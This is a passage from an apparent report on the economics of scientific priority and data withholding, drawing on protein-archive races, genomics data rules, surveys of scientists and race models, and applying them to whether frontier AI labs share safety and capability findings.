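| 0.9 | 0.01 | $80,000 |

A dominant lab thus risks almost no credit by waiting to publish, since it will probably be first with both steps anyway, so even a minor commercial worry is enough to make it wait. This applies only to the choice between publishing now and publishing later. A dominant lab that never publishes gives up all the credit, along with any recruitment benefit it would have brought.

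For a new safety technique, k depends mainly on whether the technique also improves the product. If a method makes a model safer but slower, competitors gain little from it, so the lab loses little by publishing it. Credit may then be enough reason to publish it, although competitors have less reason to use it.

A lab that finds a flaw in its own unreleased model is in an extreme version of the table's bottom row, because it loses no credit by waiting and might lose customers by publishing. A reputation for candour could change that by making k smaller, or even negative if customers prefer a company that reports its problems. For a flaw in a competitor's model, k is more likely to be negative from the start, since the competitor may lose customers to the lab that reports it. The lab might then publish even if the finding earned no credit, though it would have to consider whether the competitor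 would respond by looking for flaws in the lab's models.

*Incident reports* are difficult for a different reason. They earn almost no credit, so raising w, which multiplies that credit, hardly helps. Yet k may be substantial, a problem that makers of self-driving cars also have with crash data. A lab would need some other return, such as reports from its competitors. Some studies reviewed by Rotolo and colleagues suggest that companies sustain such exchanges by temporarily withholding their own findings from an industry in which others take without giving.

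### Sharing capability research in a race

In the models above, a rival's success costs the lab only money. Recent models of AI races add the possibility of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of every lab, whichever one caused it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies this idea to the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research.

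A lab in the model delays by another month only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk of catastrophe over time. For N identical labs, the reduction has to be at least

- r under a common rule that sets the same pace for all of them;
- Nr + κ(N − 1)π if they race.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. The first term contains N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second term is the reward for getting ahead. With three labs and Gan's values for the other parameters, the threshold is 0.25 per cent under the common rule and about 8.3 per cent in a race. The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a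 6 per cent chance under the common rule.

Gan then considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so there would be no reward for trying. Each lab's research would also make every lab's models more dangerous, so each lab would take the whole danger into account. The threshold would fall to r and the labs would slow to the 69-month pace, even though no rule limits their speed.

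These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chooses κ to produce that split. If the race would take less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ produces it. A common rule still has an advantage if the danger is much lower. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent.

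Publication would also have to be complete and immediate. A lab that publishes late keeps its lead while it waits, and private research gives it a reason to speed up again. The model leaves out that published findings would also reach foreign competitors, and it includes nothing that would make the labs publish.

Credit could help with that, but it might also revive the race. Even if every lab could use a finding at once, only one would get credit for it, so researchers who cared enough about being first would still want to work faster than their rivals. A scientific race with less money at stake could replace the commercial one.

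### Helping a rival to be safe

Gan's result about publication concerns capability findings and does not carry over to safety findings, because if labs share only their safety methods, each can still get ahead on capability and win the prize. Gan states that publishing the two kinds of finding has different effects but does not model the publication of safety findings separately. The other recent race models that Gan summarises don't seem to address it either. They cover questions such as how the number of competitors affects speed, or whether two firms can slow down when they can't see each other's capabilities.

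Gan tests what happens when safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive at every lab, which is roughly the effect that wide sharing of methods might have. If the labs kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But they respond to the lower danger by racing faster, so it falls only to 66 per cent. Across the larger improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain. On these assumptions, sharing safety methods is worthwhile but reduces the risk much less than slowing the race does.

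A lab has a selfish reason to share safety methods, because it loses everything if a competitor's model causes a catastrophe. Gan's payoff formula can be used to estimate roughly how strong that reason is. Suppose one of the three labs has a method that would reduce the hazard from each competitor's models by a tenth. If it gives the method away and no lab changes speed, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 25 to 27.4 per cent, which increases the lab's expected payoff by almost 10 per cent.

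Now suppose the lab could improve its chance of winning the commercial prize by selling its safety method as an exclusive feature. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. The lab should then share the method if secrecy would add less than about 6.5 percentage points to its one-in-three chance of winning. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead of 75, the limit drops to about 1.3 points. So two labs with the same finding and customers could reasonably make opposite choices because one thinks catastrophe is more likely.

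The labs as a group should prefer sharing in either case, because the others gain whatever chance of winning one lab gives up, and all of them benefit from the reduced danger. Like the research teams in Strevens's model, they might all agree to a contract that requires everyone to share. Felstead (2025) makes a similar practical argument in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, saying that labs that exchange methods and incident reports would adopt good techniques sooner and avoid duplicating work or repeating one another's mistakes.

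Felstead also warns that labs may avoid such arrangements because they fear antitrust action, even when that fear has little basis. A published paper probably carries less legal risk than a private agreement between competitors, and it earns credit, which a private exchange usually doesn't. But a private exchange may be the only way to share details that would help an attacker.

All this assumes that the competitor uses what it learns. If a method makes a model slower or more expensive, cautious labs may adopt it while the most reckless one ignores it. The lab that published the method gets little of the protection it hoped for, and may have slowed down only the competitors that worried it least. A lab therefore has a stronger selfish reason to share methods that add little delay or expense. Unfortunately, those methods are also the most likely to have commercial value, because a cheap way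 to make a model more dependable is easy to sell.

A company that sells safety also has reason to publish, since customers can't easily check its claims. Drug companies have a similar problem, and the review by Rotolo and colleagues describes how they use journal articles to persuade doctors, who trust articles more than advertising. But evidence that a product works need not show competitors how to make it, so a lab can publish good test results for its model and keep the training method secret. This would earn it credit and help sales, while giving other labs almost nothing they could use to make their own models safer.

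## Records of priority races in biology

The example of Ana's race with Ben assumes that whoever finishes a step second gets no credit for it. This is hard to check against real research because scientists who lose a race often abandon the project, leaving no paper to count, and two papers on the same topic may report different discoveries. Structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules, is one of the few fields where economists have largely avoided both problems.

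### An archive that keeps the losers

To find a protein's shape, scientists usually grow it into crystals, fire x-rays at them and model its structure from how the rays scatter. This takes months or years. Nearly all journals in the field then require them to upload the structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 and holds more than 150,000 structures.

Scientists usually deposit a structure around the time they send their paper to a journal. The archive records the date but keeps the structure hidden, even from the journal's reviewers, until the paper comes out two to six months later. If no paper appears, the archive releases the structure after a year. It also groups proteins by the similarity of their chemical sequences, so an economist with no training in biology can tell when two teams have solved the structure of the same protein.

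Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these records to find races. They looked for teams that had already deposited a structure when a rival's version of the same or a very similar protein became public. Such a team had finished its work without seeing the rival's, and would probably have been first without that rival. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 projects, or about 5 per cent of the projects in their sample.

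In one race, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, both worked to determine the structure of a pair of proteins that clear toxins together. Leiden collected its experimental data seven months before Irvine did, but Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine's structure became public that June with a paper in *Science*, and Leiden's in August with a paper in the less prestigious *Journal of Molecular Biology*. Over the next five years, the Irvine paper received 52 citations and the Leiden paper 39.

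### The cost of coming second

That result is fairly typical. Losing a race lowered a project's chance of publication by only 2.6 percentage points, from 88 per cent for winners, and its chance of reaching one of the ten leading journals by about 6 points, from 32 per cent. Losers also received 21 per cent fewer citations over five years, leaving them with about 44 per cent of the two papers' combined total.

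About 28 per cent of winning teams came from the world's top 50 universities, compared with 22 per cent of losing teams. But the estimates hardly changed when Hill and Stein adjusted for the teams' locations, experience and past publications, and winners' and losers' structures were about equally good. Luck seems to have decided most of these close races.

Most of the citation penalty came from journal editors and reviewers. When both teams published in ranked journals, the loser received 16 per cent fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4 per cent once Hill and Stein adjusted for the journal. Leading journals rarely accepted a paper if a rival had beaten it before submission. Losers whose structures came out within a month of the winner's had no fewer citations, while those about eight months behind had roughly half as many. Some slower teams may have had weaker projects, so the delay may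 not explain the whole difference.

Losing a race hurt junior scientists more. Over the next five years, scientists on losing teams received 20 per cent fewer citations to their other work. Those with seven years or less of publishing experience received 34 per cent fewer, and were 12 per cent less likely to publish again in the life sciences during that time. A researcher who depends on grants might reasonably worry more about these effects than about the citations to one paper.

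Reputation could outweigh priority. When two teams had similar reputations, the winner got about 55 per cent of the combined citations. A well-known team that beat an obscure one got 65 per cent, but an obscure team that beat a well-known one got only 46 per cent. This is roughly what we would expect from Rubin and Schneider's model, in which well-connected scientists collect more of the credit. It is discouraging for independent researchers who hope that being first will make up for not having a famous institution behind them.

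These figures all describe teams that had finished their work. Hill and Stein also studied 1,778 projects whose teams had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. These teams took about 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost later. They tended to add more proteins to the paper, write more about what the protein does, and use the winner's structure as a template for their own. The winner's publication therefore helped its rivals, as assumed in the models of intermediate results. The losers in this group received 28 per cent fewer citations than the winners, but the comparison leaves out teams that gave up before depositing anything.

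### Fear of being scooped

Scientists expect losing a race to be much worse than it is. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and then that a rival had published the same result in *Science*. The table compares their average answers with the archive's records for all projects and for the races most like the one in the question.

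| | All projects | Most similar races | Scientists' expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 21% | 14% | 59% |

Only 9.1 per cent of the scientists they contacted replied, and those who worry about being scooped may have been more likely to reply. The scientists may also have been thinking of scooping more broadly, including rival papers with the same idea but a different protein, which would not appear as races in the archive. That could explain some of the gap in the first row. It does less to explain the gap in the third, where scientists expected to lose 59 per cent of the citations and similar scientists who lost races lost 14 per cent.

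What does this do to Ana's decision? Suppose that whoever comes second on a step still completes it and receives a fraction *s* of the winner's credit. Her gain from publishing step 1 immediately instead of hiding it becomes

(1 − s)(c1/2 − c2/4).

Ana should still publish if step 1 earns more than half as much credit as step 2, whatever the value of *s*, but the decision matters less to her when the loser gets more credit. If both steps are worth 1, she gains 0.25 by publishing when the loser gets nothing, and about 0.05 when the loser gets 79 per cent as much as the winner. If she believes the loser gets 41 per cent, as the surveyed scientists did, she expects to gain about 0.15.

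Exaggerated fear thus makes researchers more eager to publish steps that earn plenty of credit and to hide steps that earn little. An accurate view of the penalty would weaken both tendencies and would also make a company more willing to choose secrecy. In the earlier example, a lab that valued a unit of credit at $8 million would publish step 1 at a commercial cost of up to $2 million. With a 21 per cent penalty for second place, that limit falls to about $420,000.

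The calculation is favorable to losers because it assumes that they finish step 2 even after a rival has published it. The earlier calculation for scoop protection made hiding look more attractive because it assumed that the loser of step 2 got nothing.

### Important proteins and hurried work

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein used the same archive to test whether competition makes scientists rush. They first estimated each protein's potential, meaning the number of citations its structure could be expected to attract. They based the estimate only on facts scientists would have known beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

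High-potential proteins were about 60 per cent more likely to attract a race. Scientists finished work on them about two and a half months faster, and the results were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Quality here means how detailed the experimental data are and how well the model fits them, not how interesting the discovery is. The archive measures it in the same way for every protein. Hill and Stein also found the fall in quality when they compared projects by the same lead scientist, so careless scientists choosing important proteins does not fully explain it.

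But important proteins might just be harder to solve. Adjusting for molecule size made little difference, though size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to solve a wide range of proteins and make the structures available. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four fifths for other scientists, so their staff have less reason to care about priority.

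Quality was about 0.3 standard deviations lower for high-potential proteins than for low-potential ones in the structural-genomics groups, and almost 0.7 lower among other scientists. The groups also spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, while other scientists spent less time on them. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two quality gaps, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition.

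The comparison cancels out difficulty. If important proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for everyone, so that part of the fall in quality should appear in both groups. Subtracting it leaves the extra loss of quality among scientists who compete for priority. The structural-genomics groups solve smaller, simpler proteins on average, but that doesn't matter because the comparison concerns how quality changes with potential within each group.

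This comparison assumes that importance and difficulty are equally correlated in both groups. If the important proteins that university labs take on are unusually difficult for their size, the estimate of 0.4 is too high. If the structural-genomics groups also race a little, it is too low. Hill and Stein think the second case is more likely.

They also ran an experiment that supports their reading. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine having preliminary results for a project, and told a randomly chosen group that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing. That group planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for respondents who were told that a rival was unlikely. They also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating the main experiment. A larger survey, with more than 8,000 replies, found broadly similar effects in fields from ecology to optics,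 but it did not cover computer science. People's plans in an imaginary race may differ from what they do in a real one, but the experiment assigned the level of competition at random, which never happens in the archive.

Later teams eventually recovered about three quarters of the lost quality. They usually had to grow new crystals and start again, and the first improvement appeared after an average of 3.1 years. Hill and Stein estimate that such repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Better equipment probably prompted some of the repeats, so the higher estimates may overstate the cost of racing.

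The records also show that structural-genomics groups deposited their structures an average of about seven months after collecting the data, while other scientists took about twenty months. Part of the difference must be because the groups studied simpler proteins, but they also didn't have to write a paper before releasing a structure. Competition for credit made university scientists work a few months faster on important proteins, but writing the paper that earned them the credit may have taken longer than the time they saved.

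### Rules for releasing data

Structural biologists once had an informal custom that protected whoever was ahead. A team that crystallised a protein would announce it, and other teams would usually leave that protein alone, so the team could be open about its progress without inviting a race. As the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, the custom broke down, and scientists became secretive about what they were working on.

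*Internalizing Externalities* (Hill, Stein and Williams, 2020) describes guidelines that a committee of scientists issued in 1989. They asked authors to deposit a molecular structure when they published it, but let them keep it private for another year. Most major journals adopted the guidelines, and a leading American funder made its grants conditional on depositing. The extra year let authors make further discoveries from a structure that had taken them years to solve.

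By the late 1990s, solving a structure often took less than a year. *Immediate Release of Crystallographic Data* (Bloom, Wlodawer and colleagues, 1998) proposed ending the delay and releasing each structure with its paper. It argued that no single group could explore every use of a structure and that other scientists needed the data for comparisons and drug design. In July 1998, the archive introduced a system for releasing structures on publication, and leading journals began to require it.

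Scientists quickly began asking to hold back a smaller share of their structures. *Protein Data Bank Deposits* (Sussman, 1998) reported that a year earlier they had requested a one-year hold on more than 75 per cent of new structures. After the change, they asked to hold back fewer than 22 per cent of the 813 structures deposited through the archive's new software. Another 118 structures arrived by other routes, but even if all of those had been held back, the overall share would still have been below a third.

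Sussman called this a profound change of attitude, though he had backed the proposal and was reporting on the archive's own reform. Scientists may just have been obeying the journals. There is no comparison group, and the earlier figure is uncertain. Bloom and colleagues wrote in January 1998 that authors were holding back nearly half of new structures, after a recent drop. Still, a fall this large within months is hard to explain without the new rules.

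The reform left the priority rule intact. Scientists still got credit for their paper before anyone else saw the structure, and gave up only their head start on later work. Requiring a deposit is easier than requiring a useful one, and Hill and colleagues say that some scientists reportedly deposit too little experimental detail for others to repeat their work.

In 1996, the heads of the largest labs in the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all human DNA, met in Bermuda and agreed to post each sequence online within 24 hours of producing it. American policy had previously allowed six months. The lab heads wanted to encourage research and make it harder for anyone to patent the genes. Under the agreement, labs gave away their data long before they could write a paper about it.

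This resembles the contract to share that Strevens described, but his rival teams lacked a way to enforce it. The project had enough control over its labs to do so, and no lab had to share while the others kept their data private. Hill and colleagues contrast this with astronomy, where observers usually get six to eighteen months of exclusive use before an observatory releases their data. A longer period gives scientists more reason to collect data but makes others wait longer to build on it.

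### Genes and mice under private control

Two studies measure what other researchers lose when someone restricts access. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied Celera, a company that raced the public Human Genome Project. Celera sold access to its sequences and restricted their use. Its control over a gene ended when the public project sequenced the same gene, and the project had sequenced all of Celera's genes by the end of 2003.

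Williams compared Celera's genes with genes that had been public from the start, and followed Celera's genes before and after they became free to use. Celera's control reduced later research and product development by roughly 20 to 30 per cent. The restriction lasted only about two years, but research on Celera's genes still lagged behind research on the always-public genes after it ended.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, studied a move toward openness. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice for medical research, and academics found its terms burdensome. In 1998 and 1999, agreements between DuPont and the US National Institutes of Health made it much easier for academics to use and exchange these mice. Murray and colleagues compared research that built on them with research that built on other engineered mice, before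 and after the agreements. Openness brought in new researchers and widened the range of questions studied, and it did not reduce the number of new engineered mice that scientists created.

In both cases a company was protecting income, so neither study shows how scientists respond to credit. They do show that withholding can hold back other people's research even when it is brief or partial. If safety findings are at all like genes in this respect, a lab that delays a useful method by two years may discourage follow-on work, and publishing the method later may not bring all of that work back.

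### From proteins to AI models

In Hill and Stein's survey, 80 per cent of structural biologists said they seldom or never circulate papers before a journal publishes them. AI researchers commonly post preprints, which give a finding a public date as soon as the paper is finished. Races in AI can therefore end much faster, and a team that loses by a week can post its own version before anyone could plausibly accuse it of copying. Hill and Stein excluded protein races decided by less than two weeks, so their results don't show the effect of losing by a week, but in the races they included, losing by less than a month didn't reduce citations. Preprints also reduce the power of journal editors, who caused most of the penalty for losing in biology, though readers may then rely more on a team's reputation.

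The evidence on rushing probably applies better to safety tests than to new techniques. Hill and Stein expect competition to harm quality where researchers agree on which problems matter and where good work depends more on steady effort than on sudden insight. Testing a well-known model for deception meets both conditions. But two teams testing the same model may design different tests and learn different things, while two teams working on the same protein are looking for one correct structure. The second team to publish its safety tests would then add more than the second team in a protein race, and could lose less credit.

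The effects of priority races would be difficult to measure in AI safety research, because nobody requires researchers to deposit their findings before they publish. A team that drops its work after losing a race usually leaves no trace, so a count of published papers would miss it. Safety research also has no agreed measure of quality comparable to the fit between a protein model and its data. The number of examples used in a test doesn't show whether the test would have caught the behaviour it was designed to detect.

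Commercial interests further weaken the comparison, because an AI lab may have a product to protect. About 85 per cent of the scientists in *Scooped!* worked outside companies and nonprofit laboratories, and patents on protein structures were rare, so most of them earned nothing by keeping a structure secret.

Safety researchers could still borrow the sealed deposit. A team would upload its test results to an archive that recorded the date and kept them private until publication, or for a year at most. This would prove who had finished first without pressing anyone to publish early, and would eventually make abandoned work public. Biologists accepted such a system because journals wouldn't publish them otherwise. That threat matters little to a company that doesn't want to publish, so someone the labs can't ignore, such as a regulator or a large customer, would have to impose the requirement.

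## Surveys, interviews and experiments on withholding

The protein archive contains only work that scientists finished and deposited, so it can't show how often they refuse a colleague's request for data or leave the important part out of a conference talk. To study such withholding, researchers have mostly had to ask scientists what they do. A few have instead run experiments in which they set the rules for sharing or competing.

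### Refusing a colleague's request

Scientists often ask each other for data or materials that a published paper leaves out. Eric Campbell, a health-policy researcher at Harvard, led a team that surveyed life scientists about how these requests turn out. The survey went to 3,000 scientists at the 100 American universities with the most federal health-research funding, and 1,849 replied. *Data-Sharing and Data-Withholding in the Genetics and the Life Sciences* (Campbell and Bendavid, 2003) reports that 47 per cent of geneticists who had asked other academics for data, materials or information about published work had been refused at least once in three years.

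The geneticists had made about nine requests each, according to HealthDay's *Selfish Science* (2002), and colleagues turned down only 10 per cent of them. But 28 per cent of geneticists said the refusals had left them unable to confirm a published result, and 21 per cent had abandoned a line of research because of them.

Geneticists who admitted refusing requests could give more than one reason. Eighty per cent said the request took too much effort, 64 per cent wanted to protect a student's or junior colleague's ability to publish, and 53 per cent wanted to protect their own. More of them cited effort than credit, but the two are hard to separate, because a scientist who doesn't fear competitors may be more willing to make the effort.

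Only 12 per cent said they had refused a request, while 47 per cent had been refused. One explanation is that a few sought-after labs receive most of the requests, and scientists who received many were indeed more likely to refuse some. Another is that scientists who leave an email unanswered don't count that as a refusal.

In *Data sharing statements*, researchers emailed 419 authors of clinical studies who had stated in print that their data were available on request. Only 137 replied, and 43 were able or willing to share without further conditions. Of the 26 who refused outright, ten cited ethical or legal restrictions, and three said they were still using the data, the reason closest to a fear of being scooped.

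Clinical data raise questions of patient privacy that most genetics data do not, but scientists in other fields also ignore many requests for data. In *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours*, 54 per cent of scientists who had published in leading journals answered a request for data, and in two earlier tests scientists ignored 49 and 86 per cent of requests. Surveys therefore probably understate how much scientists withhold. Researchers can measure withholding more accurately by sending requests, but they learn less about why it happens, because scientists who don't reply give no reason.

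### Credit or money

Campbell's project also asked geneticists about results they had not yet published. American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* (2002) reports that about 30 per cent had kept such results from other academics at least once in three years. Of these, 75 per cent said that protecting their students' ability to publish was a very important reason, and 67 per cent said the same of protecting their own. Only 21 per cent said it of agreements with industry sponsors.

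People may prefer to give reasons that sound good, such as protecting a student rather than a sponsor. Comparing scientists with and without industry ties avoids this problem. Among geneticists with no such ties, 12 per cent usually or always held back unpublished information at professional conferences. The figure was 15 per cent for those whose only tie was research support, and 19 per cent for those who could gain personally, for example by owning part of a company. Geneticists with commercial ties were somewhat more secretive, but the rate among those without ties was still nearly two-thirds of the highest rate.

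Money may not fully explain even the difference between 12 and 19 per cent. Geneticists who could gain personally were also more likely to say that a rival had scooped them after they shared something (40 per cent, compared with 28 per cent of other geneticists). They may work in more crowded areas, where credit is harder to win.

Of all the geneticists who had shared early, 35 per cent reported being scooped, and 52 per cent said that sharing had led to collaboration and new publications. The first figure could be too high, because a scientist who loses a race may blame an earlier conversation even if the rival was already ahead, and because structural biologists, at least, greatly overestimate the danger of losing one.

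Hong and Walsh (2008), in *For Money or Glory?*, tried to measure the two motives side by side. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom had asked American academics whether they felt safe discussing their current research with others doing similar work, and whether they worried that someone would beat them to it. A 1998 survey repeated the questions with slightly different wording. The table gives the percentage who were at least slightly worried and the percentage who did not feel safe talking to everyone.

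| Field | Worried, 1966 | Worried, 1998 | Secretive, 1966 | Secretive, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental biology | 63 | 81 | 55 | 87 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 68 | 45 | 55 |
| Physics | 68 | 67 | 48 | 64 |

Biologists became more worried and much more secretive, as we would expect if competition for credit causes secrecy. Physicists became more secretive without becoming more worried, so something else must also have changed. Commercial work at universities grew over the same period, but the 1966 survey had no questions about it.

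Hong and Walsh used the 1998 survey to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Worry about being beaten to a result was the best predictor of secrecy. Each step up a four-point scale of worry roughly doubled the odds of a more secretive answer, and the effect was stronger for biologists than for mathematicians and physicists. Applying for patents made no clear difference in the full sample.

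Industry funding was associated with more secrecy, while having an industry collaborator was associated with less. Hong and Walsh suggest that a company whose scientists collaborate with academics often cares more about getting timely, tailored information than about keeping it exclusive. A company that only provides money may treat the university lab as a subcontractor. If this also holds in AI safety, academics who collaborate with a frontier lab's staff could be more open than those who only receive its funding.

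These estimates come from only about 200 scientists, and the effect of industry funding was no longer statistically significant when Hong and Walsh filled in missing answers. Campbell's team had found nearly the reverse. Scientists engaged in commercial activity were more likely to refuse requests, but those with industry funding were not. The two surveys measured different kinds of secrecy, since Campbell's covered requests about published work and Hong and Walsh's covered conversations about unfinished work. Still, the evidence on commercial ties is less consistent than the evidence on competition.

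Hong and Walsh also couldn't establish whether the worry or the secrecy came first. A scientist who tells others nothing probably hears less about their progress and might worry more as a result.

### Private favours and public talks

Sending data to a colleague carries different risks for a scientist than presenting unfinished work at a conference. *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Competing Academic Researchers* (Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) models the decision to do each and tests both models on a survey of bioscientists.

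In the first model, a rival asks a scientist for help. Helping makes the rival more likely to win their current race, and the scientist's reward comes later, if the rival turns out to have something she needs for another race. Let α be the probability of that. She should help if

α × gain from the returned favour > (1 − α) × cost of helping.

The loss from helping is multiplied by 1 − α because, in the model, the later race replaces the current one if it happens. Say each prize is worth 100, and helping would lower her chance of winning by 10 percentage points and take work worth 2, for a total loss of 12. A returned favour would raise her chance in the later race by 10 points and give her materials worth another 8, for a total gain of 18. She should help if α is above 40 per cent. If both prizes were twice as large, α would have to be above 44 per cent. The rival would also be more tempted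 to accept her help and never return it, so it matters whether breaking such a promise would ruin his reputation.

A scientist who gives a public talk gets feedback right away, and perhaps some credit. But a listener may use her result to finish first without acknowledging her. In the model, the winner acknowledges her only if a third person is likely enough to notice the theft. If she had solved half the problem, and the winner would lose as much reputation from exposure as the prize is worth, the chance of exposure has to be above 25 per cent for him to acknowledge her. In a race between two people there is no third person, so the winner never acknowledges her.

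A dated preprint or forum post reduces this danger, but it does not stop a reader from using the result to finish the project first.

Haeussler and colleagues surveyed 1,173 bioscientists at universities and public research institutes, about four fifths of them in Germany and the rest in the United Kingdom. Those who described competition in their field as tougher were less willing to share, whether publicly or privately. Those who thought patents mattered for their reputation were also less willing, especially to share publicly, since in most countries presenting an invention publicly can destroy the right to patent it. The analysis included competition and patents together, so patents do not fully explain the effect of competition.

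Professors were more willing than untenured scientists to answer requests, but no more willing to present unfinished work. This fits the model, because someone who may soon leave academia can't rely on favours being returned. Independent AI safety researchers on short grants are in a similar position, so they may have little reason to help a rival privately, even if they gain as much as anyone from posting their work publicly.

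Members of larger teams answered more requests but presented unfinished work less often. Haeussler and colleagues think large teams can prepare data more easily and already have plenty of colleagues to give feedback. A frontier lab has even more people to ask, so its staff probably gain less from showing early work to outsiders than a lone researcher does.

But the survey gives only limited support to the idea that the priority rule itself causes secrecy. Respondents rated how highly peers regard whoever finds a result first, and their ratings had no detectable effect on either kind of sharing. Scientists who thought that publications mattered for their reputation were, if anything, slightly more willing to present early. Perceived toughness of competition did predict secrecy, and scientists told the interviewers that they competed for funding and students as well as publications. Reducing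 the rewards for being first might therefore do little for openness if researchers still had to compete for the same few grants.

### Telling others before publication

Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues (2018), in *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results*, extended this work to 7,103 academics in nine fields. In seven of the fields, more scientists disclosed results before publication than kept them private. They did so to get feedback, credit and collaborators. Some, particularly in fields that rely heavily on formulas, also wanted to deter others from working on exactly the same problem.

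The example of Ana and Ben leaves out that last motive, because Ben always keeps racing. If publishing step 1 persuades him to switch projects, it improves Ana's chance of winning step 2, so she has more reason to be open than the earlier calculations implied. This could easily happen in AI safety, where a newcomer who sees an established group well ahead on one problem has many others to choose from.

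Researchers who disclose a result before publication may still withhold part of it. Thursby and colleagues found that scientists in some fields were more likely than those in others to leave crucial results out of their public presentations. Only about 6 per cent of researchers disclose ideas before they are sure the results are valid, according to Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication*.

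Computer scientists are the closest group in the survey to AI safety researchers, and they were among the least open. About 40 per cent of them shared results early, compared with 55 per cent of engineers, Physics World reports. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, an older survey of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, compared the life sciences with computer science and chemical engineering. Trainees in computer science and chemical engineering were more likely than those in the life sciences to report refusing requests, according to Lab Online's *Secret science business*.

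This may be surprising given how much computer scientists post online. The definition of early sharing could partly explain it. Where researchers can publish a few months after finishing, they have less time and less need to share anything beforehand. Computer science also covers far more than AI, and the survey predates the recent growth of the frontier labs.

About 70 per cent of the variation between fields was associated with differences in what scientists believed about norms, competition and commercialisation. That figure combines all three, so it doesn't show how much is due to credit. In interviews for *How Do Scientists Define Openness?*, researchers who worked with animals or human subjects worried about being scooped more often than plant scientists, whose field is less crowded. One biologist doubted that sharing early was dangerous in most basic science, since only "a handful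 of people" could follow the work.

### Two experiments

Scientists who share may differ in many ways from scientists who don't, and surveys can adjust for only some of the differences. An experiment avoids this problem by giving similar people different rules. Boudreau and Lakhani ran such an experiment in an online programming contest on a computational biology problem, reported in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (2015). They divided 733 participants into matched groups, according to their working paper, *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (2013). One rule let participants see and reuse one another's solutions during the contest, and the other made solutions public only at the end.

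The Innovation Growth Lab, which collects experiments on innovation policy, reports that more people took part and worked harder when solutions stayed private until the end. They also tried a wider range of approaches, though they spent much of their effort on poor ones. When solutions were open from the start, many participants studied others' submissions, including some who submitted little themselves. Scores rose smoothly and eventually clustered around the best ones, but participants tried fewer approaches.

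The formal models of intermediate results mostly leave out this drawback of openness. They assume a fixed series of steps, so sharing can only save time. In the contest there were several routes to a solution, and seeing a good one early drew people away from the others. The Innovation Growth Lab concludes that early disclosure is probably more useful when an effective solution already exists, and that disclosure at the end is probably more useful when nobody has found one. In AI safety, this would favour sharing early improvements to a test that already works. It would also be a reason to let several groups work separately for a while on a problem that nobody knows how to approach, provided they publish eventually.

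Because the organisers decided when solutions became public, the contest shows how early sharing affects a group's work, but not whether people who want credit would choose to share early. The stakes were also low, since the total prize pool was $18,000 and nobody's career depended on the result.

Tiokhin and Derex varied competition instead of disclosure. In the tile-guessing game from *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, players racing an opponent gathered less evidence and made more mistakes. The experiment was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before Tiokhin and Derex collected the data, so they could not choose their hypotheses to fit the results.

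Tiokhin and Derex also tested whether competition made people work harder, using a version in which players had to solve arithmetic problems before they could uncover tiles. They found no clear evidence that competition made players solve the problems faster. Competing players saved time mainly by looking at less evidence.

A player who guesses wrongly in the game loses one small reward and starts again, whereas a scientist who publishes a mistake may damage her reputation for years. That should make real researchers more careful than the players. But researchers also have much more to gain from winning, and the records of protein research suggest that real races lower quality too. The game is therefore better evidence that the pressure to rush exists than of how much it would affect AI safety research.

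### Crash data as a competitive asset

The contest and the game also left out employers. Self-driving car companies are among the closest parallels to frontier labs, because they too use machine learning in products that can hurt people, and they could learn from one another's accidents. Robohub's *Why companies don't share AV crash data and how they could* describes Sandhaus and colleagues' interviews with 12 people who worked on safety at such companies.

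Sandhaus had expected the companies to have much more in common. Each had built its own data set in its own way, and they shared little knowledge. Interviewees described practical difficulties, but Sandhaus and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was that companies had too little to gain from sharing.

They identified two reasons for this. Records of crashes and near-crashes can reveal how a company's machine-learning models and supporting systems work, and companies spend a great deal to collect and organise them. The interviewees also saw safety knowledge as private knowledge that gave their company an advantage over competitors. Even sharing data between teams within a company could be politically difficult.

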